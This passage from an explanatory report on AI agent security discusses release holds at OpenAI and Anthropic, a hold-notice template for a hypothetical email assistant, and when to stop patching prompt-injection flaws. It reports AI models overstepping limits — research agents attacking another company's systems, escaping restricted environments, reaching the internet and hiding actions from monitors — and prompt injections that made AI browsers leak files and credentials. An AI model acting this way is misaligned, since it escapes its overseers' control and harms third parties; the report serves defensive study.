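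But consent is worth much less when people cannot judge what they are agreeing to. Microsoft's security researchers can measure how often attacks succeed, but a home user cannot. The statement "Agents may be vulnerable" is true whether attackers hijack a product once in 100 attempts or once in 100,000. The person who consents may also not be the one who is harmed. In Windows, only an administrator could turn the features on, but this turned them on for everyone who used the computer. A hijacked agent can also expose letters from people who have never used Windows.

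The objection applies to confirmation requests too. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, the user may have to decide whether to continue. OpenAI admits that a detailed explanation is not always available, partly because of its privacy commitments. A user who knows the task may recognise a false alarm. But if the agent has done something subtle, the user is poorly placed to overrule the monitor, which OpenAI built because people miss such things.

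The objection is weaker when customers get control as well as responsibility. OpenAI lets the administrators of business accounts limit Astra to approved websites and applications and control what it uploads and downloads. A law firm knows better than OpenAI which of its files are confidential, so it makes sense for the firm to set those limits. The developer still needs to tell customers how often attacks succeed, and to choose safe default settings for those who never change them.

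The email company could fairly let users decide whether the assistant may read a folder, since they know what is in it, but it should not ask them to accept a 1% hijack rate that failed the company's own criteria. If it still offers file search as an experimental option, it should count the people who turn it on as part of the release, include their expected losses in the residual risk, and have the executive sign to accept that risk.

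## Holding a release and deciding when to resume

If the executive refuses to sign, the email company has to hold the assistant back and decide what would change her mind. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several holds in 2025 and 2026, and some had much clearer conditions than others.

### Why developers hold, and what they stop

A developer may hold a release because the system failed a test, because something went wrong in use, or because the developer has raised its standard. The reason should determine what ends the hold. A system that failed a test should pass a new version of that test. If something went wrong in use, the existing tests evidently missed something, so the developer needs to find the cause, fix it and look for similar weaknesses. A developer that raises its standard first has to write the new one down so that people can tell when the system meets it.

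The effect of a pause also depends on whether the developer stops training, internal use or public release. Postponing a release protects customers, but the model can still do damage from inside the laboratory. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that attacked Hugging Face, so a hold on releases would not have prevented that attack. Pausing training does not affect the models that customers already use. News reports tend to call all of these a "pause", so readers can easily think a company stopped more than it did.

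### A failed test: GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and reports that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems had told CBS News that the model fell slightly short of the standard for staying within its authorisation. An agent with this fault that was asked to tidy one folder might also reorganise another simply because it had access.

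Under OpenAI's framework, its leadership makes such decisions on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The hold applied only to the new version, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI ended this hold in November by launching GPT-6.2 Astra instead of releasing the held model. Replacing a model is a reasonable way to end a hold, provided the successor must pass the test its predecessor failed. Otherwise a company could escape a bad result by changing the version number. The test also needs new scenarios, because engineers will probably have trained the successor on the old failures, and it may have learned to avoid those without becoming more careful in general. OpenAI has not published the standard for passing, so outsiders cannot confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra met it.

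### An incident: OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped work in several steps after the attack on Hugging Face. It first paused the use of frontier models on its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. On 7 August it paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

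On 18 August OpenAI disclosed two more holds. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved. The Astra work that already met the new rules also continued. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, which was sensible because stopping safety research would have delayed the work needed to end the hold.

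To resume, an individual workload had to meet new rules on isolation and monitoring, most of which an inspector with access to the systems could check. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" but did not specify how much. According to *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

OpenAI was also ambiguous about why it slowed down. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it described them as part of a broader tightening of standards. Yet OpenAI's own announcement attributes the slowdown to two developments, the attack and evidence that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might be a Critical model. Both explanations can be true, but they call for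 different evidence before work resumes. If the attack was the reason, OpenAI had to show that its agents could no longer get out in the same way, whereas if the reason was Astra's ability, it had to show that the new environments could contain a more skilful attacker than the one that had already escaped.

One of the August rules was that compromising a single workload should not give an attacker unauthorised access to the internet. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Some of the work that OpenAI had allowed to continue could therefore still reach the internet. The new controls may not yet have covered that part of the system, since OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to implement them.

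OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. By the same account, they escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed what they found, improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

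The search also helped people outside OpenAI. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw.

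The agents' attacks are better evidence for resuming than a few quiet weeks would have been, because rare breakouts may not happen in so short a period, just as they may not happen during a pilot. If an agent broke out once every two months on average, the laboratory would need six months without a breakout to be 95% confident that breakouts had become rarer. Most laboratories would not wait that long, so they have to attack their own systems before resuming, as OpenAI did.

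In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI still claims only that it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. There could be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect, so the claim depends heavily on how well the monitors work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

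The public learned only on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. OpenAI was then still reviewing what its agents had done since the summer, and it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Keeping all training on hold until such a review is complete would be unreasonable, because the review could take many months. But a developer that resumes during the review should say so and commit to stopping again if the review finds a route that the repairs did not close.

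### A raised standard: Anthropic's holds of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely, and he describes three holds at Anthropic.

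The first concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one led to the delay.

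Anthropic also found that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models needed, so it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. This is closer to failing a test than to raising the standard, although Anthropic may have done both. Finally, it delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

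Some press accounts confused Anthropic's pause on releases with its training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay accurately on releases and internal use, but presents the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. A reader could conclude that the model would come out in January, but that is when Anthropic hopes to start training its next model, which it will then have to finish and test. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also opens with the releases, but describes the training delay separately.

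Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued while Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models.

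Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* offers some support for this, reporting METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, stopping all work for six weeks would lose as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year before. But Anthropic did not stop all work, and its researchers could use the time to find better training methods, so the model whose training starts in January may be less than six weeks behind.

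Anthropic will also try out a 14-day hold after it finishes training each model that advances the frontier. During the hold, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security research once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait longer, roughly 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and to let a government agency extend the wait.

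A fixed period is easy to state, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research. That line can be hard to draw because, for instance, a better way to detect cheating during training makes a model more honest but may also make it better at the tasks it used to cheat on. If Anthropic published a list of borderline projects and how it classified them, outsiders could at least see whether the exception was growing.

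### A release that nobody could undo

The holds described so far concerned models that stay on a company's own servers, but OpenAI has also delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish for anyone to download. On 11 July 2025, days before the planned release, Sam Altman announced on X that the company needed time for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take, and pointed out that OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out.

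OpenAI wanted more evidence before taking the irreversible step of releasing the model's weights. It had disclosed no failed test, and there had been no incident. Testing the model as it stood would not have been enough, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals and teach it new skills.

OpenAI therefore imitated such an attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on relevant biology tasks, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges. Even then, it did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in either area, and it performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI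 also had outside experts review the method. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, 25 days after Altman's announcement.

OpenAI's test was well suited to the decision because it measured what others could turn the model into with further training. However, OpenAI could use only the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better ones. A developer that can withdraw a model may reasonably resume its release with some doubts and watch what happens. If the release is irreversible, the developer should leave a wider margin between the worst result in its tests and the threshold.

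### Which conditions an outsider could check

The table compares what each developer wanted before it would continue.

| Hold | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Date | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Staying within its authorisation reliably enough | None | Very little, without a figure for the bar |
| OpenAI's research workloads, summer 2026 | Training and use of models with tools | New isolation and monitoring rules | None | Most of the rules, given access to the systems |
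| OpenAI's largest training run | Reinforcement learning | More evidence of alignment | None; restarted on 28 August | Very little |
| OpenAI's September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use | Security tests, repairs and better monitoring | None; ended on 1 October | The Brotli flaw, but not the internal repairs |
| Anthropic's next model | Pre-training | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | Review in January | That Anthropic told investors about a delay |
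| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release | Better misuse classifiers | None | Whether a model comes out, but not the standard |
| Anthropic's internal deployment | Full use by staff | More testing, monitoring and controls | None | Very little without access |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Publication of the weights | Further tests and a review of high-risk areas | None | The tests, but only after publication |

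In most of these cases, the decision to resume rested on the managers' confidence. The public could not have confirmed beforehand that any of the developers had met its condition. The open-weight model was the easiest to check, since anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests once the weights were published. But if they had found a serious danger, it would have been too late to withdraw the model.

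Outsiders can more easily confirm that a hold took place than that it ended for good reasons. Tech Trenches complains that only Anthropic knew the original date for pre-training, but the same post notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so the delay was probably real. The disclosure does not help investors or anyone else judge whether the weights are secure enough in January.

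Outside evaluators could help with that judgement. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises this commitment but doubts that laboratories are giving evaluators all the access they promised. Even with complete access, evaluators can only check written conditions. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, which an evaluator cannot measure. An evaluator could confirm a condition such as "Testers with an employee's credentials failed to copy the weights in four weeks".

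Anthropic's delay is the best of these examples on timing because it has a minimum length, includes a month for review, and continues if progress is too slow. Staff may restart before the work is finished if a date is the only condition. Without a date, a hold can drag on because nobody has to look at it again, or end quietly while the people who were worried are away.

### Whether the holds show that the criteria work

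There is a good case that these holds show companies taking their safety rules seriously. OpenAI gave up a planned product release because the model did not meet its standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI slowed its training in August, and a delay could have put off investors. The September pause led to real repairs. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, which he has said probably cost the company a significant part of its lead.

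But the written criteria left the companies a great deal of choice. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified the safeguards, yet some training and testing of Astra continued in August 2026. OpenAI could fairly reply that it then had only preliminary evidence, and that this work met its strictest security rules. But this means that its promise to halt took effect only when OpenAI itself judged that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had even more freedom, because in February it had dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Amodei calls Anthropic's recent measures voluntary.

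Some of the holds also came late. OpenAI restricted its research clusters in July only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. It reacted faster in September, starting the wider pause the same day its own monitoring detected a problem. In August, Anthropic publicly insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, but by November it had decided that it needed better ones.

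The suspicion that the holds were good publicity is strongest for Anthropic's essay, which appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading, although investors could have read about the training delay in October. The shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy them at that day's close, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic had also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The hold on pre-training therefore cost it little revenue at the time, though it may cost more when the next model arrives late.

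A hold can be good publicity and still be justified. If companies got no credit for stopping, they would have less reason to do it again. Whether a company would stop against its managers' wishes matters more than the publicity, and these cases give little evidence that it would. They do show that worried managers will stop valuable work for days or weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" to replace ad hoc decisions.

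Amodei's proposed legislation would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities, so the company that loses money by waiting would no longer make the final decision. He prefers this to limiting the computing power that developers may use for research, because a blocked developer could get permission to continue by making its technology safer.

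Some critics think even a reliable system of short holds would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would require many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. This objection is strong, because a promise to stop means little if no result would trigger it. A company with a faulty email assistant can avoid that mistake by deciding in advance which results would keep the assistant on hold.

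### A template for a hold notice

The hypothetical email company should write its hold notice on the day it pauses the release, before anyone knows the result of the next test. The right-hand column shows what it might write after the assistant fails its first test.

| Entry | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| What stops | The release to all 50,000 users, from 1 March |
| What continues | Repairs and tests on dummy inboxes; no staff member uses the assistant on real mail |
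| Reason | Failed test: 12 hijacks in 1,200 hostile messages, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.7% against a limit of 0.5% |
| Who decided, and who may end the hold | The named executive who signs the acceptance |
| Condition for resuming | At most 11 hijacks in 4,000 new hostile messages, and no successful attempt to make one assistant pass an attack on to another |
| Who checks | A tester outside the project, who also writes the new messages |
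| Review date | 12 April |
| If the assistant fails again | The hold continues, and within a week the executive chooses between redesign and cancellation |
| Who hears about it | Customers who were expecting the assistant, on the day the hold begins and on the day it ends |

The original criterion requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 0.5%, and 11 hijacks is the most that a test of 4,000 messages can have and still meet it. If the engineers have reduced the true hijack rate to 0.2%, as they expect, the assistant has about a 90% chance of passing. If the rate is still 0.5%, the chance is only about 2%.

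After an incident, the notice should also describe what happened, whom it affected, what caused it and how testers tried to reproduce it after the fix. If the company is raising its standard, the notice should include both the old and new requirements. The company can publish all of this without revealing the wording of the attacks that worked.

Without the entry about a second failure, the executive could face another failed test in April with no agreement about what to do next and a sales team that has already waited six weeks. The company will be tempted to leave the entry out, because in March nobody wants to plan for a second failure.

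## Recognising when patches are no longer enough

If the email assistant fails its second test, the executive must either redesign it or cancel it. Her engineers will probably ask to patch it again instead. Patches are cheaper and don't change the product's features, so she needs a good reason to refuse. The redesign would be an architectural change, which alters what a system's parts may read, reach or do so that a whole class of attack fails or does less harm.

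### OpenAI's patch cycle for Atlas

In December 2025 OpenAI described how it finds and repairs weaknesses in the agent inside its Atlas browser:

1. An automated attacker, which is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, writes a prompt injection.
2. A simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, often several times.
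3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacks that succeed.
4. Engineers use the same attacks to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives.
5. OpenAI sends the update to users and continues the search.

OpenAI can also imitate attacks it sees criminals using and put them through the same cycle. Its automated attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

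According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the updated agent notices the email that had previously made it send a resignation letter, and asks the user what to do. A patch should achieve at least this much, since OpenAI had already seen the attack. OpenAI gave no success rate from before or after the update, and did not say how long it takes to fix an attack after finding it or how many legitimate tasks the new safeguards interrupt. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is gaining on attackers or only keeping up with them.

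### Six signals for a redesign

A company that keeps such figures for its own product can look for six signals that patching is failing, though each can also be a false alarm.

| Signal | What to measure | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks arrive faster than repairs | Share of time during which a known attack works | A conference or a bounty brings in many reports at once |
| Unrelated findings share one cause | Share of findings that engineers trace to the same design decision | An ordinary coding error in the same product |
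| Results improve on fixed tests but not against adaptive attackers | Hours that skilled testers need to break each new version | The testers have improved, or have access that criminals lack |
| Each patch blocks more legitimate use | Harmless messages blocked for each hijack prevented | A badly tuned filter that engineers can adjust |
| New permissions raise the harm per success | Expected loss per month | A permission that a hijacked agent cannot use without approval enforced by ordinary software |
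| The criterion is out of reach even at the best rate achieved | The best rate in a comparable test, against the limit | A test too small to show that the system meets the limit |

### How long users are exposed

Suppose that the email company has released the assistant and needs 14 days to repair it each time somebody finds an attack that works. After each repair, 30 days pass before the next successful attack. The share of time during which users are exposed is:

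repair time / (repair time + time until the next successful attack)

This gives 14/(14 + 30), or about 32%. If the next attack starts arriving after only nine days, the exposed share rises to 14/(14 + 9), or 61%. The engineers are working as fast as before, but users are now exposed most of the time. To return to 32%, the company would have to cut its repair time to about four days. To get below 5%, it would have to finish each repair within about 11 hours. Since it cannot retrain a rented model, it would have to rely on filters and permissions.

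The formula assumes that no new attack appears during a repair. If attacks appear at random, every nine days on average, and each takes 14 days to repair, at least one will be working about 79% of the time. Both figures count only the attacks the company knows about. A criminal may have used an attack for weeks before anyone reported it, so the company should date each attack from its earliest sign in the logs.

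One short interval between attacks is weak evidence that patches are no longer enough. If attacks arrive at random every 30 days on average, the next has about a one in four chance of coming within nine days. Three such intervals in a row would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, which is a much better reason to act.

News coverage can also make attacks seem more frequent than they are for any one company. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. A company should count only the attacks that work on its own product, though it would be alarming if all four did.

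### Blocked mail, new permissions and unreachable limits

As filters get stricter, the number of harmless messages they block for each hijack they prevent can rise quickly. Suppose the assistant's users receive a million emails a day and 1,000 hostile ones a month. One filter cuts the share of hostile emails that hijack the assistant from 1.0% to 0.5%, but blocks 0.1% of harmless email. It prevents five hijacks a month and blocks about 30,000 harmless messages, or 6,000 for each hijack prevented. A stricter filter lowers the hijack rate only to 0.4% and blocks 1% of harmless email. It prevents one more hijack a month and blocks another 270,000 harmless messages. Before concluding that filters have reached their limit, the engineers should try tuning the stricter one, since developers have sometimes greatly reduced wrongful blocking without an obvious loss of security.

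Expected losses can also grow while the hijack rate falls. At a hijack rate of 1.0% and an average cost of $20,000 per hijack, the company expects to lose $200,000 a month. If a patch halves the rate, but the product team also lets the assistant pay invoices and this raises the average cost to $50,000, the expected loss rises to $250,000 a month.

Whether the criterion is out of reach depends on how strict it is. Suppose the second test produces 14 hijacks in 4,000 messages. The measured rate is 0.35%, but the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.59%, which is above the 0.5% limit, so the assistant fails. This is a poor reason for a redesign, because an assistant with a true rate of 0.35% could probably pass a larger test of about 12,000 new messages. But if the company needed a rate of one in 10,000, a larger test would not help. In Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.2% of single attacks succeeded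 against even Claude Opus 5, one of the most resistant models, which is 20 times that limit. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but a gap that large suggests the company should limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

### Repeated flaws in ordinary software

Ordinary software provides better records of what happens when developers block an attack without removing its cause. Maddie Stone, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, counted 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker can repair them) detected and disclosed in the first half of 2022 (Stone, 2022). At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days exploited in 2021.

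In some cases, the developers had blocked only the route used in the original demonstration, and attackers reached the same flaw by another. In others, a later change to the software undid the repair. Stone traces one flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were found exploiting it in 2022.

Half is a high share, but it comes from a small sample. Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* puts the full-year figure at 17 out of 41, or 41%. Stone had put the share for 2020 at 25%. The number of flaws detected is also an uncertain guide to security, because a fall can mean that attackers have become better at hiding. Researchers detected 69 zero-days in 2021 and 41 in 2022, but The Record's *Google* quotes Stone's warning that "the reality is more complicated" than a clear win.

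Stone's remedy was to patch more thoroughly. She thought better patches and regression tests, which check that old flaws have not returned, could have prevented at least half of the 18 zero-days. She recommended finding the root cause of each flaw, looking for variants, checking whether the proposed patch removes the cause, and making the attacker's general method harder to use again.

The email company can follow much of this advice. For example, before it releases a patch, it can ask testers to reword the blocked message and try again. But if it traces a hijack to the model's inability to separate instructions from data, it cannot patch the cause. Its engineers then have to identify which permission made the hijack harmful, because they can change that permission.

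### Recurring attacks on AI browsers

AI browsers have been in public use long enough to test some of these signals. According to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, the browser company Brave found that hidden instructions on a web page could make Perplexity's Comet browser misuse a user's Gmail account. Perplexity tried to fix this in 2025, but Brave later found that the weakness remained.

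A second Comet case shows the difference between blocking an attack and removing a permission. On 22 October 2025, Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet send out files from the user's computer. *PerplexedBrowser* gives the later dates. Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026, 93 days after the report. Four days later, Zenity told Perplexity that the same files could still be reached another way, and Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February. Users were therefore probably exposed for the 112 days between the report and the second patch.

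The second patch made a small architectural change: code outside the model prevented the agent, but not the user, from opening local files. Zenity's researchers say in TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked* that this holds "no matter the prompt or the situation". An attacker could still hijack the agent, but should no longer be able to use it to access those files.

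Engineers can make mistakes in a boundary like this too. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported in August that Zenity had bypassed Perplexity's block on file access twice. The earlier timeline lists only one bypass, so the boundary may have failed again after February. Even so, Perplexity could look for and close gaps in a file-access rule, but it could not list every wording that might mislead the model.

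In June 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack that worked on six AI agents: Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Chrome extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. In a controlled test, a malicious page got all six to copy login details from a private code repository and hand them over. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the finding on 24 June.

LayerX had reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. By its account, OpenAI fixed it, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and the other three companies did not respond. If LayerX is right, OpenAI's fix shows that a company can block one particular attack despite the shared cause. LayerX does not report whether a variant would still work on Atlas.

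The result for Anthropic's extension shows why a company should track all its open attacks together. LayerX reported a separate flaw in the same extension on 27 April, and LatestLY reports that Anthropic released an update nine days later, though concerns remained. That was a fast response, but if Anthropic's patch for the January report had failed, users remained exposed to that attack while the company fixed the newer flaw.

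Some flaws in an AI browser don't justify redesigning it. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* describes another attack on Anthropic's extension. The attack depended on an ordinary programming error in a part of Anthropic's website that the extension trusted, and Anthropic fixed the error with an update. Counting this attack as further evidence against the design would exaggerate the problem.

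*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) provides the best evidence that vulnerabilities share a cause in the design. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading another, so a malicious page cannot read the bank statement in the next tab. An agent with access to both pages can carry information from one to the other.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. They stole data across websites in Atlas, and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for similar attacks if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that the same-origin policy in those products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The AI features in Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer but more limited.

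Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported to OpenAI that a protection between websites, which used to hold regardless of what a page contained, now depends on the model. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That response is reasonable if the problem is a particular injection, which OpenAI could then train its model to resist. But blocking one more injection would still leave the protection dependent on the model.

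In August 2026 Zenity presented a wider study, which found more than 20 security issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. Atlas had the strongest protections, but Zenity still made it message every contact in a user's WhatsApp account, inviting them to take the same step that had set off the attack. This resembles the outbreak that made an early release of the email assistant look so damaging.

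SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that only Google patched everything Zenity had reported to it. The other vendors said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before. According to Notebookcheck, some described the behaviour as intended. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that attacks on Claude and Atlas that Zenity had disclosed in late 2025 and early 2026 were still unpatched in August. OpenAI told reporters it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year. Both accounts may be true, since an update can stop many attacks but miss these.

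Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, says, "This is not a bug we can patch away". Zenity profits if customers believe him, and its demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner reached a similar view of the cause by a different method, and LayerX had found one attack that worked on six products. This agreement is the strongest argument for changing the architecture of AI browsers. The evidence on repair times also supports such a change for Comet and Anthropic's extension, though it covers only a few flaws.

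The evidence on permissions is also worrying. The newsletter post *open sesame* points out that Comet, Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension all give the agent access to accounts the user is already logged in to. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, but The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes this as a product reorganisation and reports no retreat from browsing. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the replacement will support account logins, downloads and multiple tabs. Reports of attacks on Atlas will stop because the product is gone, but much the same design will continue in other products, with more functions.

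Outsiders can say little about the other signals. None of these reports measures how much legitimate use each patch blocks, and the demonstrations give no success rates to compare across versions. Developers' own disclosures do not supply the missing evidence, because no two of the four laboratories in Yellow's *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* measured the same thing.

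### Which signals come from published guidance

The advice to look for a shared cause comes from Stone's guidance, though she wrote it for ordinary software. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise developers of AI browsers to consider the overall architecture as well as defences in the model, but they do not say when patching should stop. Research on adaptive attackers supports testing with such attackers as well as with fixed tests. The six cyber security agencies' advice to limit permissions supports tracking how much harm each successful attack does.

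The rest is inference, including the exposure formula as a test for redesign, the count of blocked messages per hijack prevented, and judging all six signals together. There may be no agreed standard for deciding when to stop patching an AI system, so a company should set its own limits in advance, as it does for a release. The email company might start a redesign if a known attack works for more than a third of any three-month period, or if three hijacks in a row do serious harm through the same permission. Its engineers would then have to explain why a signal was a false alarm, instead of the executive having to prove that every future patch would fail.

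### The case for more patches

Patching has a better record than these stories suggest. When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, its safeguards had reduced the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, and newer models and safeguards have since brought the rates in its browser tests close to zero. The attacks changed between tests, but the improvement is probably real. If a company had begun a long redesign in 2025, a better model might have made part of the work unnecessary by the time it finished.

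A redesign can also take too long to protect people already using the product. Suppose the email assistant receives 1,000 hostile messages a month, and 1% of them hijack it. If the engineers spend nine months on a redesign without patching the current version, the company should expect 90 hijacks before they finish. If patches reduce the rate to 0.2% after six weeks, it should expect 15 hijacks in those six weeks and another 15 in the remaining seven and a half months. Even if patching delays the redesign by six weeks, the expected total rises only from 30 to about 33.

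This strongly supports patching during a redesign, but it doesn't justify skipping the redesign. At 0.2%, the assistant would still be hijacked twice a month for as long as it ran, and every new permission could make those hijacks more harmful. The company can't count on steady progress, since Claude Opus 4.8 was sometimes easier to hijack than its predecessor. It also can't count on fixes being permanent, which the release-time formula assumes.

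Some architectural changes are also quick. Perplexity released its second patch for Comet 15 days after Zenity reported the bypass, because it had to restrict one permission rather than rebuild the browser. The executive can therefore ask her engineers to identify a permission they could remove this week, and let them continue patching once they have removed it.

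## Redesigning the system to limit what an attack can do

Removing one permission is the smallest kind of redesign. Designers can go further by assuming that some hostile messages will always take control of the model, and limiting what it can do when that happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this rule, so they look for narrower agents that can.

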